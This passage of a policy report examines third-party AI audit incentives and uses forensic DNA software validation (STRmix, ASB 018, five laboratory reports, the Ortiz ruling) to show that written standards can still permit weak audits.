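The experiment suggests that Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result will not be enough. A factory in Gujarat could put pressure on its auditor without offering a bonus for a good reading, because an auditor who reported a bad one could expect to lose the next year's contract. A frontier developer will have the same power over its auditor. It may have more, since only a few companies are large enough to need this audit, and losing one as a client could cost a specialist firm much of its income.

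Illinois could copy parts of the new system without much difficulty. The state already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. It could collect audit fees in the same way, choose the auditor itself and stop developers from replacing auditors whose findings they dislike. Random assignment would be harder with very few qualified firms, and the state would have to exclude any that had recently worked for the developer.

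The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from central payment, random assignment, repeated measurements or rewards for accuracy. The repeated measurements may be the hardest to reproduce in AI audits. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. A second auditor in Illinois could check whether a developer had run a promised test or kept a required record. But if the two auditors disagreed about whether a safeguard was strong enough, the state would have no agreed measurement to settle the dispute.

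## Forensic DNA software: what audits show when standards do exist

US forensic laboratories have written standards for checking software before anyone relies on it, which AI auditors mostly lack. The laboratories use statistical software to interpret mixed DNA samples, and its results can help convict someone of murder. A laboratory that adopts the software has to find out whether it works on the laboratory's own samples, much as a hospital that buys a sepsis model has to find out whether it works on its own patients. A study published in April 2026 found that a laboratory could satisfy the main standard without finding this out.

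### How the software weighs a mixed sample

A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people. Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in the genome. At each place, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. An instrument shows these as peaks on a chart. In a mixture, people's peaks overlap, some alleles are too faint to detect, and the instrument adds false peaks.

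Probabilistic genotyping software handles this uncertainty by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the chart is if the suspect contributed DNA than if an unknown person did. Suppose a gun carries DNA from two people, one of them its owner. At one place the chart shows alleles 12, 14, 16 and 18. The owner has 12 and 14, so the other person must have 16 and 18, as the suspect does. If 10% of the alleles in the population at that place are 16s and 5% are 18s, the chance that a random person has this pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. Ratios from independent places multiply, so three places like this would give a ratio of one million.

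Now suppose the peak at 18 might be false, and a person with two copies of 16 would explain the chart equally well. The probability that a random person has two copies is 0.10 × 0.10, or another 1%, so the ratio falls to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. The software considers a vast number of such explanations. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it isn't, but neither shows how the DNA got onto the gun.

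The analyst must first tell the software how many people contributed DNA to the sample. To estimate this, they count the peaks at each tested location on the DNA and divide by two, so six peaks suggest at least three people. False peaks can make the estimate too high, and shared alleles, which are common among relatives, can make it too low.

The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide (cited in Jin, Asemota and colleagues, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, April 2026).

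### What the standards ask of a laboratory

The most specific standard is ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board. Anyone with a material interest may join the committees that write the board's standards. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2015) came from a working group of about 50 scientists, mostly from government laboratories. These guidelines are voluntary in name, but a defence expert testified in a New Jersey murder case that a laboratory has to follow them to get federal funding or use the national DNA database. The FBI's quality standards cover a DNA laboratory's work more generally.

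ASB 018 requires two rounds of testing. The developer or another laboratory does the first, and each laboratory then carries out its own "internal validation" before using the software in casework. Jin and colleagues treat the internal validation as an audit. It is a second-party audit, because the customer does it. The laboratory must use samples whose contributors it knows, and must address four properties:

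- **accuracy**, whether the software gives the ratio that someone could calculate by hand or with another program
- **sensitivity**, whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute
- **specificity**, whether it supports the absence of people who did not
- **precision**, how much the ratio varies when the software analyses the same data again.

The samples must represent the range of casework the laboratory intends to analyse, and must include poor-quality ones, such as degraded DNA. The laboratory must also "consider" what happens when an analyst gets the number of contributors wrong.

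Unlike the bicycle helmet rule, ASB 018 has no pass mark. It also sets no minimum number of samples. The laboratory's own technical leader approves the documents that show conformity.

### Five validation reports

Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports on STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages. They found only these five in a voluntary public repository, although they expect that around 100 exist.

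The researchers identified every "shall" requirement in ASB 018 that applied to internal validation and usually interpreted it as permissively as possible. For the requirement to evaluate user inputs, for example, they asked only whether a report included any experiment that changed an input. On this reading, all five reports complied. The researchers then coded the standard and its factsheet for what validation was meant to achieve and the reports for what the laboratories had done, and compared the two.

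| Laboratory | Year | Number of contributors used to test sensitivity and specificity | Mixtures designed to include relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2016 | Estimate | No |
| Colorado | 2018 | Estimate | Yes |
| Palm Beach County | 2019 | True number | No |
| New York City | 2021 | Estimate | No |
| Maryland | 2024 | True number | Yes |

The Palm Beach and Maryland tests used the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case never knows, so they left out a common source of error. In New York's 2021 report, users set the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed several real contributors. Colorado's report is the only one that includes both estimated contributor numbers and relatives. But the developer supplied its summary and data, so the estimates may have come from the developer's staff rather than the analysts who would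 use the software.

None of the five laboratories explained why the number of samples it tested was sufficient. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures, whereas New York had used 40 in 2021, and Maryland measured precision on a single four-person sample. Even if STRmix had handled all 17 mixtures correctly, its failure rate on five-person mixtures could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. All five laboratories measured accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest kind, although ASB 018 also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable.

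The laboratories also did not clearly state in advance what error rate they would accept. Maryland found that up to 1.3% of comparisons with non-contributors wrongly pointed towards them and that up to 16% of comparisons with real contributors wrongly pointed away. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's 2021 report said that a trained analyst would notice and correct one kind of wrong result, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

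The study has limitations. Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the reports are older than the standard. An accreditor might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses about this software, and both have done so for defendants. The researchers relied on published reports, so they could have missed limits that a laboratory had set in its operating manual.

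### A limit that depended on the analyst's count

San Diego's police laboratory had validated STRmix for mixtures of up to five contributors, and its manual classified mixtures of six as unsuitable for comparison. The 2024 ruling in *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz* (FindLaw) shows how a sample can get past such a limit.

Police had found a gun in a car in which Ortiz was a passenger. The analyst estimated that a swab from the gun contained DNA from five people, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. Krane, testifying for the defence, counted 12 peaks at each of several places in the DNA profile, which implies at least six people. The analyst thought two of the peaks were false. But nobody had told the analyst that the car had also carried a mother and daughter, who necessarily share alleles.

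The laboratory's own validation gave reason to doubt the count of contributors, because its analyst had got the number wrong for 45% of five-person mixtures. In a study by 31 laboratories, analysts got the number wrong for 64% of five-person mixtures and all six-person mixtures, and their wrong counts were always too low.

Prosecutors replied that such mistakes usually make the software more cautious about including someone. San Diego's tests had produced some false inclusions after an undercount, but the highest ratio was 539, a millionth of the figure for Ortiz. The argument is serious, and STRmix may well have been right about him. But none of the studies in evidence was designed to measure the effect of a wrong count on six-person mixtures. The judge would not extrapolate from simpler mixtures and excluded the evidence.

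San Diego had used its tests to set a limit on the software's use, a step that Jin and colleagues found missing from the five reports. But the limit could not reliably protect Ortiz, because the laboratory had no dependable way to tell which samples exceeded it.

### Vague wording or easy tests

Jin and colleagues mainly blame the wording of ASB 018. A laboratory can meet a requirement to "address" precision by testing one sample, or to "consider" a wrong number of contributors by changing the number and noting that the likelihood ratio changes. The standard covers performance and user inputs in separate clauses, so a laboratory can test each without measuring how the inputs affect performance. It also defines the system as software and hardware, leaving out the analyst.

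Three of these laboratories finished their tests before the standard existed, so its vague wording explains how weak tests could comply but not why those laboratories chose them. ASB 018 seems to have accepted what laboratories were already doing. The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems, First Edition* (2018), a record of comments on a draft, includes an objection that the text would not apply retroactively to laboratories that had already validated their software. The final version only advises those laboratories to review their earlier work.

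Another possible explanation is that laboratories choose tests they expect to pass. A poor result could keep a costly program out of use or give defence lawyers evidence to use against it for years. Testing accuracy only on one-person samples fits this explanation, as does calling errors "expected" without having said beforehand what to expect.

Laboratories trying to get flattering results would probably not have published New York's 25 wrong counts or Maryland's 16%. Habit and convenience could explain many of their other choices, since they relied on the SWGDAM guidelines and a reporting template from STRmix's developers. Proving that a laboratory avoided hard tests on purpose would require its original test plan and a list of any tests it dropped. A laboratory also has little need to choose easy tests when there is no pass mark, because it can run a hard one and call any result acceptable.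 The vague standard is therefore the better-supported explanation for why these reports could comply, but the reasons for the laboratories' choices remain uncertain.

Leaving laboratories some freedom is reasonable because they handle different kinds of samples and the programs work differently, so a test that matters for one may be pointless for another. When SWGDAM proposed more detailed guidelines in 2025, the chief scientist of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, complained that they centred on the problems of validating STRmix, a rival program (Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*). In a draft of the new guidance, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, SWGDAM tells laboratories to choose data that challenge the software and to include samples that may be unsuitable for it, but still lets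 each laboratory decide which studies are relevant.

### The defence of the laboratories and vendors

Vendors point to the amount of testing behind their products. Cybergenetics' *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2023), a statement that TrueAllele complies with ASB 018, cites more than 40 validation studies, eight of them published. After a critical review by presidential science advisers, STRmix's developers responded with the 31-laboratory study, which covered 2,825 mixtures.

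Courts have often accepted this kind of evidence. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Brann (2023) found TrueAllele testable and peer reviewed. He also counted compliance with the standards in favour of admitting its results, in a passage that Jin and colleagues quote.

In the murder case *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, the defence argued that ASB 018 was inadequate because it sets no minimum threshold for results. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge (Lemieux, 2025) ruled that STRmix was reliable and that both laboratories had used it reliably. He said that a laboratory's technical leader is responsible for deciding whether results are sufficient, and that this is standard scientific practice. He also noted that both laboratories were accredited to the standard. His answer gives an outsider no way to tell whether the technical leader decided well.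 The ruling also confuses the board that wrote ASB 018 with the accreditation body ANAB.

In NIST's more cautious review of the field, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for the job. But they found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess the method's reliability. They also dropped their original aim of judging the reliability of likelihood ratios across forensic cases, largely because no sample has a single true ratio to compare with the software's answer, even when testers know whose DNA the sample contains.

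Several laboratories told NIST that accreditors had already reviewed their studies, and invited its team to review them privately. The team declined. Butler and colleagues explain that a private review would only shift people's trust from the laboratory to NIST. They want laboratories to publish their data and the profession to set minimum requirements for it.

### Whether a missing standard explains weak audits

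DNA laboratories have standards, but these five reports suggest that they still do not produce strong audits, so missing standards may not be the only reason AI audits are weak. A standard can go through a formal consensus process, use the word "shall" throughout and still let the assessed organisation choose the samples and decide what counts as good enough. New York's bias audits have a similar weakness, because they can follow the city's rules and measure little. AI auditors may find this weakness harder to avoid, because they often lack test cases with known answers, which a DNA laboratory can make by mixing samples from known people.

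ASB 018 could require much more of laboratories without setting a single error rate for all of them. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do and the steps that must come before it. Before testing, a laboratory would have to record which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept. Anyone could then check whether the software met the laboratory's limit and dispute whether that limit was too lenient.

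Even the present standards have had some effect. One Texas state laboratory reported only partial adoption of ASB 018 from October 2023 until May 2025, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*. The laboratory had yet to adopt the provisions on documenting validation studies and making proof of conformity available for review. In the Ortiz case, the judge cited SWGDAM's guideline that laboratories should test the range of contributor numbers they intend to analyse. The defence could therefore identify a specific test that San Diego had never done, whereas a job applicant cannot do this from a table of impact ratios.
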